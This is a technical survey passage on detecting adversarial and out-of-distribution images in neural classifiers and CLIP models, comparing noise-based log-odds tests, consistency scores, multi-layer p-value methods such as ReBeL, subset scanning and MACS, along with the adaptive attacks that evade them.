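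Against an attacker who knew about the noise and prepared for it, detection on the WideResNet fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false alarms, and accuracy after correction fell to 56.0%. On attacked pictures, the method then had almost no advantage over adversarial training.

### Why noise moves the logits back

Since each logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate features h, the change in the log-odds is

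gₖ(x, η) = (wₖ − w_y) · (h(x + η) − h(x))

The test therefore measures how far noise pushes the features in the direction that favours k over y. An attack has already pushed them the other way, from the true class towards the wrong one. If the perturbation works only with the picture's exact pixel values, noise disrupts it and the features move part of the way back. A clean picture has no attack to undo, so noise doesn't push its features in any particular direction.

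Several measurements support this account. Attacks changed the features much more than random noise of about the same size. Roth and colleagues found that adding noise to attacked pictures moved their features further towards the original class than adding noise to clean pictures moved theirs towards any other class. They also mapped the average probability of the original class around attacked pictures. This probability rose on either side of the attack direction, so the attacked pictures seem to lie in narrow cones surrounded by the original class's region.

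The original class is also the natural one for an attacked picture to return to, because the picture stays close to its source. Under PGD with a bound of 8/255, its distance from the original was 7.5% of its distance from the nearest other picture in the dataset. With weak to moderate noise, the probability of the original class rose faster than that of any other alternative, but it never became the highest. The test therefore uses the direction of the change rather than the label predicted after noise.

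Attacked pictures were, on average, slightly further from a decision boundary than clean ones. Roth and colleagues used DeepFool to find the shortest path to a boundary, and the average distance was 0.37 for attacked pictures and 0.27 for clean ones. This counts against the simpler explanation that attacked pictures lie so close to a boundary that any disturbance can push them across it.

However, random noise rarely follows the shortest path to a boundary. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a random step typically covers only 1/√3072, or about 1/55, of its length in any one direction. If the boundaries were flat, noise would need a length of about 15 to cover a distance of 0.27 and about 20 to cover 0.37, so attacked pictures would be the more stable ones. Their fragility therefore probably comes from the shape of the region around them, not from their distance to its edge.

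According to *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019), clean pictures lie close to a boundary with every other class, but they resist random noise because the pockets of misclassified pictures nearby are sparse. The paper's detector checks for both properties by adding noise and counting the gradient steps needed to change the label.

The distance of 0.37 applies to PGD. For DeepFool, whose pictures lie almost on the boundary, it would be close to zero.

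### Weak noise and strong noise

Under weak noise, attacked pictures can be more stable than clean ones. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) measured how far noise moved a picture's feature vector in CLIP, relative to the vector's length. When the noise changed each pixel by at most 1/255 or 4/255, the vectors of pictures attacked with PGD moved unusually little. Only stronger noise moved them disproportionately far. The researchers called the stability under weak noise "false stability" and suggested that the attack traps a picture in a small region of the feature space.

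Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, measured the movement across a wide range of noise strengths. Attacked pictures moved slightly less than clean ones under weak noise and much more under stronger noise. This happened with both uniform and Gaussian noise. Strong changes of colour or geometry also moved attacked pictures further than clean ones. In two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, the difference between clean and attacked pictures largely disappeared. This fits the idea that the effect comes from fragile regions, which adversarial training removes.

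False stability is compatible with the log-odds test because how far noise moves a picture is a different measurement from the direction it moves in. Weak noise might move an attacked picture only a short way but straight back towards its original class, and move a clean picture further but in directions that hardly affect the log-odds.

Noise strength strongly affects detectors that use distance alone. Xing and colleagues treated a picture as attacked if its features moved little under weak noise, then altered it to push it away from its current features. Malik and colleagues kept this defence but applied it when the features moved a lot under strong noise, of up to 24/255 per pixel. Averaged over eight datasets, clean accuracy rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on attacked pictures stayed almost the same, at 69.6% compared with 69.7%. They chose the threshold on those same datasets,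 but it also improved the balance between clean and attacked accuracy on ImageNet and four of its variants.

In these experiments, strong noise alone often restored the right label. Adding noise of up to 48/255 to every picture raised CLIP's accuracy under attack from 0.01% to 60.5%, though it also made clean pictures harder to classify. The limited recovery that Roth and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't hold in general.

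### Attacks that imitate clean logits

Within months, Hosseini and colleagues (2019) raised the main objection to the log-odds test in *Are Odds Really Odd?* They found that the test detected less than 2.2% of adversarial inputs made to have logits like those of clean inputs, even with a false positive rate of 5%.

This is a problem for any published logit statistic. A detector reduces each picture to a few numbers and accepts it if those numbers look normal. On CIFAR-10, many different pictures can produce nearly the same ten logits, and some of them may be attacks. Hosseini and colleagues could still evade a detector trained on the imitations, even after repeated rounds of retraining. They concluded that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Their CIFAR-10 experiments don't prove this for every possible statistic, but anyone proposing a new one needs to show that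 it is an exception.

The result also shows how little moderate success in a defence-aware test can guarantee. Roth and colleagues had tried several defence-aware attacks, and their 71.4% detection rate was for the strongest one they found, but a stronger attack existed.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a way to judge such claims before anyone breaks the detector. Suppose a detector accepts and correctly labels a clean picture, and either rejects or correctly labels every picture within a distance ε of it. The detector can then be turned into a classifier that resists all attacks within ε/2:

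1. If the detector accepts the incoming picture, use its label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use that picture's label.

The search must succeed, because the clean original lies within ε/2 of the attacked picture. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label must be correct. The search would be far too slow in practice, but it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data limits robust classifiers more than computing time does. A detector that looks too good therefore implies a breakthrough in classification, which its inventors usually don't mention. Of the 14 published detectors he checked, 12 implied such a breakthrough.

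The log-odds test was one of the two exceptions. Tramèr estimates a detector's robust accuracy by subtracting its false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors from 100%. For the seven-layer network under the defence-aware attack, this gives 100 − 2.8 − 24.5 − 6.2 = 66.5%, which matches the 66% in his survey. The best classifier at the time had a robust accuracy of 79% at half the distance, so the claim was plausible. For the WideResNet under ordinary PGD, the same calculation gives 95%, which would have been a breakthrough if it had applied to all attacks. The log-odds test still failed against stronger attacks, so a plausible estimate is no evidence that a detector is secure.

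### Attackers who ignore the test

A detector may be useful even if an expert could evade it, because many attackers may not know that it exists or may reuse pictures made for another purpose. Malik and colleagues rely on this assumption when they attack the public CLIP model before any defence is added. They consider this realistic because attackers can download the model but may not know how a company has protected it.

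Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a simple noise detector on chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina. Their classifiers give a probability of disease. The detector adds noise to a picture eight times, takes the median change in this probability, and flags the picture if that median exceeds twice the standard deviation measured on clean pictures. Averaged over four attacks, three network designs and the three kinds of image, it caught 94.8% of attacked pictures with 3.0% false alarms.

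These attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, which probably made it easy for noise to change it back. The averages also exclude attacks that failed. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that an attack that resists noise would be hard to make, but they didn't try to make one, and the results of Hosseini and colleagues give reason to doubt the argument. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska expect the detector to be weaker against patches, since a little noise hardly disturbs a large change to part of the picture.

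False alarms limit the value of such a test even when no attacker tries to evade it. If one picture in 1,000 is attacked, a detector that catches 99% of attacked pictures and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones raises about 11 alarms per 1,000 pictures, of which only about one is real. This may be acceptable if each alarm leads to a quick second check, but not if it blocks a legitimate user or delays a diagnosis.

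### Consistency under six small changes

The October 2026 study by Kalita and Singh, whose energy results appeared earlier, asked when this kind of test adds anything to softmax confidence. It replaced noise alone with six mild changes: a 2° rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, weak Gaussian noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. The consistency score is

C = ½ S + ½ (1 − D)

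where S is the share of changes that leave the label the same and D is the average change in the top class's probability. If five of the six changes keep the label and the probability moves by 0.12 on average, C = ½ × 0.833 + ½ × 0.88 = 0.857.

Kalita and Singh compared scores on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives each score's AUROC, which is the chance that a clean image scores as more normal than an attacked or out-of-distribution one. Embedding displacement is how far the six changes move the penultimate-layer features.

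| Score | PGD 2/255 | PGD 4/255 | PGD 8/255 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Consistency, all six changes | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Consistency, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.910 | 0.846 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Embedding displacement | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 | 0.768 | 0.811 |

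Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.023, which means the clean picture had the higher confidence in only about 2% of pairs of a clean and an attacked picture. This happens because PGD keeps raising the wrong class's logit after the label has changed. A detector that flags low confidence would accept nearly all the attacks and reject clean pictures instead.

Flagging high-confidence inputs would reverse these results, giving AUROCs of 0.63, 0.895 and 0.977. At the largest bound, this rule would beat every other score in the table. But, like an upper threshold on the logits, it would miss foreign pictures. Consistency and the two feature-based scores are more broadly useful because they shift in the same direction for attacked and foreign pictures.

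Embedding displacement was the best score in the table against all three attacks, but it was the worst on house numbers and the second worst on CIFAR-100 photographs. The Mahalanobis distance detected stronger attacks better, probably because they moved the features further from those of clean pictures. Consistency detected stronger attacks less well, perhaps because mild changes are less likely to move a picture back across the decision boundary when it is far past it.

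The noise-only result resembles the false stability seen in CLIP. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. At the two larger bounds, the attacked pictures were usually more stable than clean ones. This may be partly because a softmax probability near 1 barely changes when the logits change slightly. The test by Roth and colleagues has the advantage of using log-odds, which don't saturate in this way.

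Before these experiments, Kalita and Singh correctly predicted that consistency would beat confidence on attacked pictures but not on CIFAR-100 photographs, and that it would not beat energy or the Mahalanobis distance on house numbers. The noise-only score detected house numbers better than confidence did, which they had not predicted.

On ordinary mistakes, consistency was slightly worse than confidence, with an AUROC of 0.904 compared with 0.920 for separating right answers from wrong ones on clean pictures. An inequality helps explain this. If γ is the gap between the top two logits and Δ is the change in the logits, the label can change only if

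γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

With a gap of 3, for example, the logits must move by at least 2.1. The original output already contains γ, so consistency can add information only through Δ. In a separate set of networks with pretrained features, Kalita and Singh found that Δ hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones among clean pictures with similar gaps (AUROC 0.515). Attacks are an exception because they give a wrong answer a large gap.

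Four of the networks were also tested against attacks designed to keep the wrong label stable under the six changes. With a bound of 4/255, ordinary PGD changed 98% of predictions, and consistency detected the attacked pictures with an AUROC of 0.81. When the attack put moderate weight on stability, it changed 70% of predictions and the AUROC fell to 0.67. With a heavy weight, the AUROC fell to 0.09, but the attack changed only 6% of predictions.

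The figure of 0.09 therefore mostly describes failed attacks. The moderate setting is more worrying for a defender, because most attacks succeeded and detection was already poor. Kalita and Singh tried only one form of this attack, with 20 steps, and do not claim robustness. A better attack might both fool the model and evade detection, as happened with the log-odds test.

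## Combining evidence from many layers

An adversarial image can have the logits of a clean one, but its activations at earlier layers may still be unusual for the predicted class. A tiny perturbation that makes the network classify a dog as a cat hardly changes the pixels, so the early activations probably still resemble a dog's. *Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers By Joint Statistical Testing* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran et al., 2020) presents ReBeL, a detector that looks for this mismatch. It measures how unusual an image's activations are at each layer, converts each measurement to a p-value, and combines the p-values into one score. It needs labelled clean images but no adversarial or out-of-distribution ones.

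### A p-value for each layer

At each layer, ReBeL finds the k clean pictures with the most similar activations and counts how many belong to each class. It compares these counts with the usual ones for clean pictures that the network assigns to the same class:

T = Σᵢ kᵢ log(kᵢ / (k πᵢ))

Here kᵢ is the number of neighbours from class i, and πᵢ is that class's usual share. T is zero when the counts match the usual shares and grows as they diverge.

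Suppose the neighbours of pictures classified as cats are usually 80% cats, 15% dogs and 5% frogs. A new picture classified as a cat has T = 0.58 if its ten neighbours are eight cats and two dogs, and T = 7.84 if they are three cats and seven dogs. The second picture might be an ordinary picture of a dog, so a test that ignored the predicted class could miss it.

The next step is to rank T among its values for clean pictures with the same predicted class. Akumu, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual formula for an empirical p-value, which they apply to single units:

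p = (1 + number of clean values at least as large) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of clean values. If 19 of 999 clean values are at least 7.84, p is 20/1000, or 0.02. Adding one to the top and bottom keeps p above zero. The p-values of clean pictures spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the scale of T, so ReBeL can compare layers whose activations differ greatly in size.

### Fisher's method

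Testing each layer separately would raise too many false alarms. With a threshold of 0.05 and three independent layers, 14% of clean pictures would fail at least one test. Fisher's method combines the p-values of L layers into a single statistic:

X = −2 Σₗ ln pₗ

If the picture is clean and the layers are independent, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. For three layers, the combined p-value is

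P = q (1 + s + s²/2)

where q is the product of the three p-values and s = −ln q.

Suppose three layers have p-values of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. Their product is 0.0004, so s = 7.82, X = 15.6 and the combined p-value is P = 0.016, which is fairly strong evidence even though each layer is only mildly unusual.

But layers are not independent, because each computes its activations from those of the layer before. In the extreme case, three layers carry identical information and all give p = 0.08. The correct combined p-value is still 0.08, but Fisher's formula gives 0.019. At a nominal threshold of 0.05, the formula would flag 12% of clean pictures if it combined three identical layers and 21% if it combined ten. Real layers are neither fully independent nor identical, but fall between the two.

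Raghuram and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the combined p-value only as a score. They compute it for clean pictures and choose a threshold that flags a fixed share of them, such as 1%. This controls false alarms however strongly the layers are correlated. But Fisher's method still counts shared evidence repeatedly, so five similar late layers can hide an unusual result at one early layer.

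They also tried two other ways of combining layers. The harmonic mean, L / Σₗ(1/pₗ), is less sensitive to correlation and gives the correct 0.08 for the three identical layers. The other method treats the statistics from all layers as one point and measures its distance from nearby clean points. It can detect unusual combinations of values even if no single value is rare, such as a high T at one layer and a low T at another when the two normally rise and fall together. It needs many more clean pictures, however.

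### Attacked or merely unfamiliar?

A low p-value for the predicted class shows that a picture is unusual for that class, but not why. An attacked dog should still look typical of dogs, while a foreign picture may look typical of nothing. ReBeL therefore repeats the calculation for every class the picture might really belong to, and uses two scores:

S_adv = (highest p-value for any other class) / (p-value for the predicted class)

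S_ood = 1 / (p-value for the predicted class)

These made-up values show how the scores behave.

| Picture | p, predicted class | Highest p, other classes | S_adv | S_ood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, classified correctly | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Clean, misclassified | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Attacked | 0.016 | 0.6 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Foreign | 0.016 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 62.5 |

S_ood is high for both the adversarial and the out-of-distribution image, while S_adv is high only for the adversarial one, so the two scores together could help identify the kind of problem. Neither score is unusually high for the ordinary mistake, and an occluded 8 that looks like a 6 could be just as hard to detect.

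On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, ReBeL detected adversarial images better than five earlier methods in almost every comparison. One exception was an attack on SVHN designed to change an image's nearest neighbours, where the log-odds test did better overall. On out-of-distribution images, ReBeL beat the two other methods that need no abnormal examples, but not the Mahalanobis detector, which was trained on out-of-distribution images.

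ReBeL can also relabel a flagged picture with the class that has the highest p-value. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent when the threshold flags 2% of clean pictures.

| Dataset | Clean | Carlini–Wagner, margin 0 | Margin 6 | Margin 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 86.7 |
| SVHN | 90.1 | 63.3 | 47.4 | 56.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 52.7 | 26.5 | 28.4 |

Without a defence, accuracy under attack would be close to zero. Deep k-nearest neighbours, an earlier method that also uses neighbours at several layers, never exceeded 20% accuracy under these attacks. But a picture counts as correct only if ReBeL both flags it and finds the right class, which it did for barely a quarter of the CIFAR-10 pictures at the larger margins.

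### Searching for the most unusual units

ReBeL reduces each layer to a single statistic, which can hide an anomaly confined to a few units. Suppose five of a layer's 1,000 units have a p-value of 0.001 and the rest are typical. Fisher's statistic over all the units rises by about 59, which is less than its standard deviation of 63 on clean pictures. The anomaly is clearer from the number of units with a p-value of 0.001 or less, which is about six when chance would produce one.

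Subset scanning searches for the group of units with the largest surplus of small p-values. Speakman and colleagues applied it to neural network activations in 2018. The underlying method comes from *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection* (McFowland, Speakman and Neill, 2013), which used it on customs records, hospital visits and network intrusions.

For a group S of N units, let N_α be the number with a p-value of at most α. Chance alone would give αN on average. One common scan statistic, the Berk–Jones statistic, measures the surplus:

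F(S) = max over α of N · K(N_α/N, α)

K(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

The search considers only groups with more small p-values than expected. Varying α lets it find either a few extreme units or many slightly unusual ones.

The search doesn't need to check all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible groups in a layer of 1,000 units. McFowland and colleagues proved that, for each α, the best group consists of the highest-priority items for some group size. For a single picture, the search therefore sorts the units by whether their p-values fall below α and checks at most 1,000 groups.

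The search makes even clean pictures look highly abnormal. With α fixed at 0.05, about 50 of 1,000 units on a clean picture have p-values below α by chance. The search can select exactly those 50, for a score of 50 × ln 20, or 150. A log-likelihood ratio that large would be overwhelming evidence if the group had been chosen in advance. An attacked picture with 80 such units scores 240, which should be compared with the scores of clean pictures after the same search.

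McFowland and colleagues describe calibrating the search by running the same scan on many clean replicas and ranking the new score among their highest scores. If the new picture scores 240 and four of 999 clean pictures score at least that high, the p-value is 5/1000, or 0.005. This also accounts for correlation between units, because real clean pictures show its effect: the number of small p-values varies much more from picture to picture, although its expected value doesn't change.

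Many ReLU units output exactly zero on most pictures, so their activations are often tied. If a unit is zero on 700 of 999 clean pictures and also on a new one, the usual formula gives p = 1, although the unit provides almost no evidence either way. McFowland and colleagues replace this single p-value with a range, here from 0.299 to 1, and calculate the share of the range below α.

The scan returns the unusual units as well as a score, which may help a researcher see what changed. It can also search over images and units together. Speakman and colleagues (2020) did this in *Deep Mining* for CIFAR-10 images attacked with BIM on a 20-layer network. Detection improved as the share of attacked images grew. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020) applied the method to speech recognition, and Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models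 in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*.

### One score for three kinds of error

ReBeL has separate scores for attacked and foreign pictures. In December 2025, Capelli and colleagues tested a single score, Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring (MACS), on both kinds and on ordinary mistakes. MACS works in four steps:

1. It compresses the input to each chosen layer into a short vector, keeping the directions that the layer's weights amplify most.
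2. It assigns the vector to clusters found in the training data. The mix of classes in those clusters gives an estimated probability for each class at that layer.
3. It places the estimates from all the layers side by side in a grid, called a classification map.
4. It computes the cosine similarity between this grid and the typical grid for the predicted class, which comes from training pictures that the network classified correctly and confidently.

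For example, the typical probabilities of "cat" at three layers might be 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, with "dog" as the only other class. A clean cat image with probabilities of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 has a similarity of 0.998 to these typical values. An attacked dog image with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 has a similarity of only 0.83, although its last-layer probability is almost normal.

Capelli and colleagues used 13 layers of VGG16 and 25 layers of ViT-B/16, both trained on CIFAR-100. The next table compares MACS on ViT-B/16 with softmax confidence and with feature squeezing, which filters the picture in several ways and measures how much the output changes. The last three columns give the percentage of bad inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of correctly classified clean pictures. All the attacked pictures fooled the network.

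| Inputs | AUROC: MACS | AUROC: softmax | AUROC: squeezing | Accepted: MACS | Accepted: softmax | Accepted: squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 55 | 57 | 75 |
| Photographs of places | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 40 | 49 | 51 |
| House numbers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 34 | 34 | 20 |
| BIM | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 51 | 69 | 37 |
| PGD | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 53 | 71 | 48 |
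| Carlini–Wagner | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 30 | 30 | 16 |
| DeepFool | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 23 | 30 | 43 |

MACS can serve as a single statistic for all three kinds of error, in the sense that it ranks each in the right direction and doesn't fail badly on BIM and PGD as softmax confidence does. But at a practical threshold it accepts about half of the BIM and PGD images and more than half of the ordinary mistakes. On VGG16 it accepts 77% of BIM images, while feature squeezing accepts 28%.

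The extra layers add least on ordinary mistakes, where softmax has the best AUROC on both networks. This is plausible because a clean picture can look like a typical member of the wrong class at every layer. A corrupted picture can also have unusual activations and still get the right label, so a detector of abnormal inputs and a detector of errors can't fully replace each other, although what they detect overlaps.

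### Response profiles in vision-language models

The October 2026 detector by Vashagh and Razavi-Far applies the idea of combining many measurements to CLIP-style models, but gathers evidence across text prompts instead of layers. It scores a picture against 70 prompts in seven groups, such as animals, vehicles and food, and summarises the scores in 43 numbers.

The table gives AUROCs, in percent, for Carlini–Wagner pictures on CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

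| Dataset | Trained on Carlini–Wagner | Trained on PGD | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6 | 90.4 | 70.4 |
| STL-10 | 98.2 | 93.4 | 62.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 99.5 | 98.7 | 99.98 |

The detector's AUROC stayed above 90% across three datasets, three image encoders and four attacks it was not trained on. The AUROC of softmax confidence ranged from 58% to almost 100%, so the profile is more dependable, though not always better. On Tiny-ImageNet with this encoder, softmax confidence beat even the detector trained on that attack for four of the five attacks.

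Removing groups of features shows which evidence matters most. For PGD on CIFAR-10, the summaries of the prompt groups alone caught 74% of attacked pictures with 5% false alarms. Adding measurements of how the picture responds to slight shifts, blur and contrast changes raised this to 88%, and the full set reached 93%. The largest gain came from these stability measurements, a kind of test that other detectors apply to a classifier's outputs.

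Against three attacks that took the detector into account, its average AUROC was 79% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on STL-10, still higher than that of the four distance-based detectors in the comparison. Combined measurements can therefore work on newer models, but the experiments didn't test ReBeL's layer-by-layer p-values. The detector was also trained on adversarial images, and the experiments didn't include out-of-distribution images.

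### Running time and clean data

The running time of these methods varies widely. Capelli and colleagues found that MACS added 2.8 times the classifier's own running time per picture on VGG16 and 0.95 times on ViT-B/16, while feature squeezing added about 290 and 180 times. The response-profile detector took 29 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 6 for softmax confidence, mostly because it ran the image encoder on three altered copies as well as the original.

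Computing empirical p-values also requires storing clean activations. Akumu and colleagues replaced these with a histogram for each unit. On a network that generates paintings and has more than 30,000 units, this reduced memory use from 834 to 570 megabytes. In a separate timing test, computing the p-values took 0.009 seconds instead of 0.033. The p-values are somewhat less precise, because units whose activations fall in the same histogram bin get the same range of p-values.

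The number of clean reference pictures limits how strong the evidence can be. With N pictures, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so 800 per class, roughly what Raghuram and colleagues had for CIFAR-10, can't give a p-value below 0.0012 at any layer. The 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures provide only 50 per class, for a minimum of about 0.02. Pooling classes would lower this minimum but lose the comparison with the predicted class. Reusing training pictures is risky because the network may fit them more closely than new ones, which would make ordinary new pictures look abnormal.

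A defender also has to rebuild the reference set after every change to the model. Retraining changes the activations even if accuracy stays the same. Rescaling a ReLU channel can leave every logit unchanged, but it could still make the channel's activations look extreme compared with the stored ones. The defender can reuse the clean images if they still represent the inputs the model receives in use, but must run them all through the new model and set the thresholds again.
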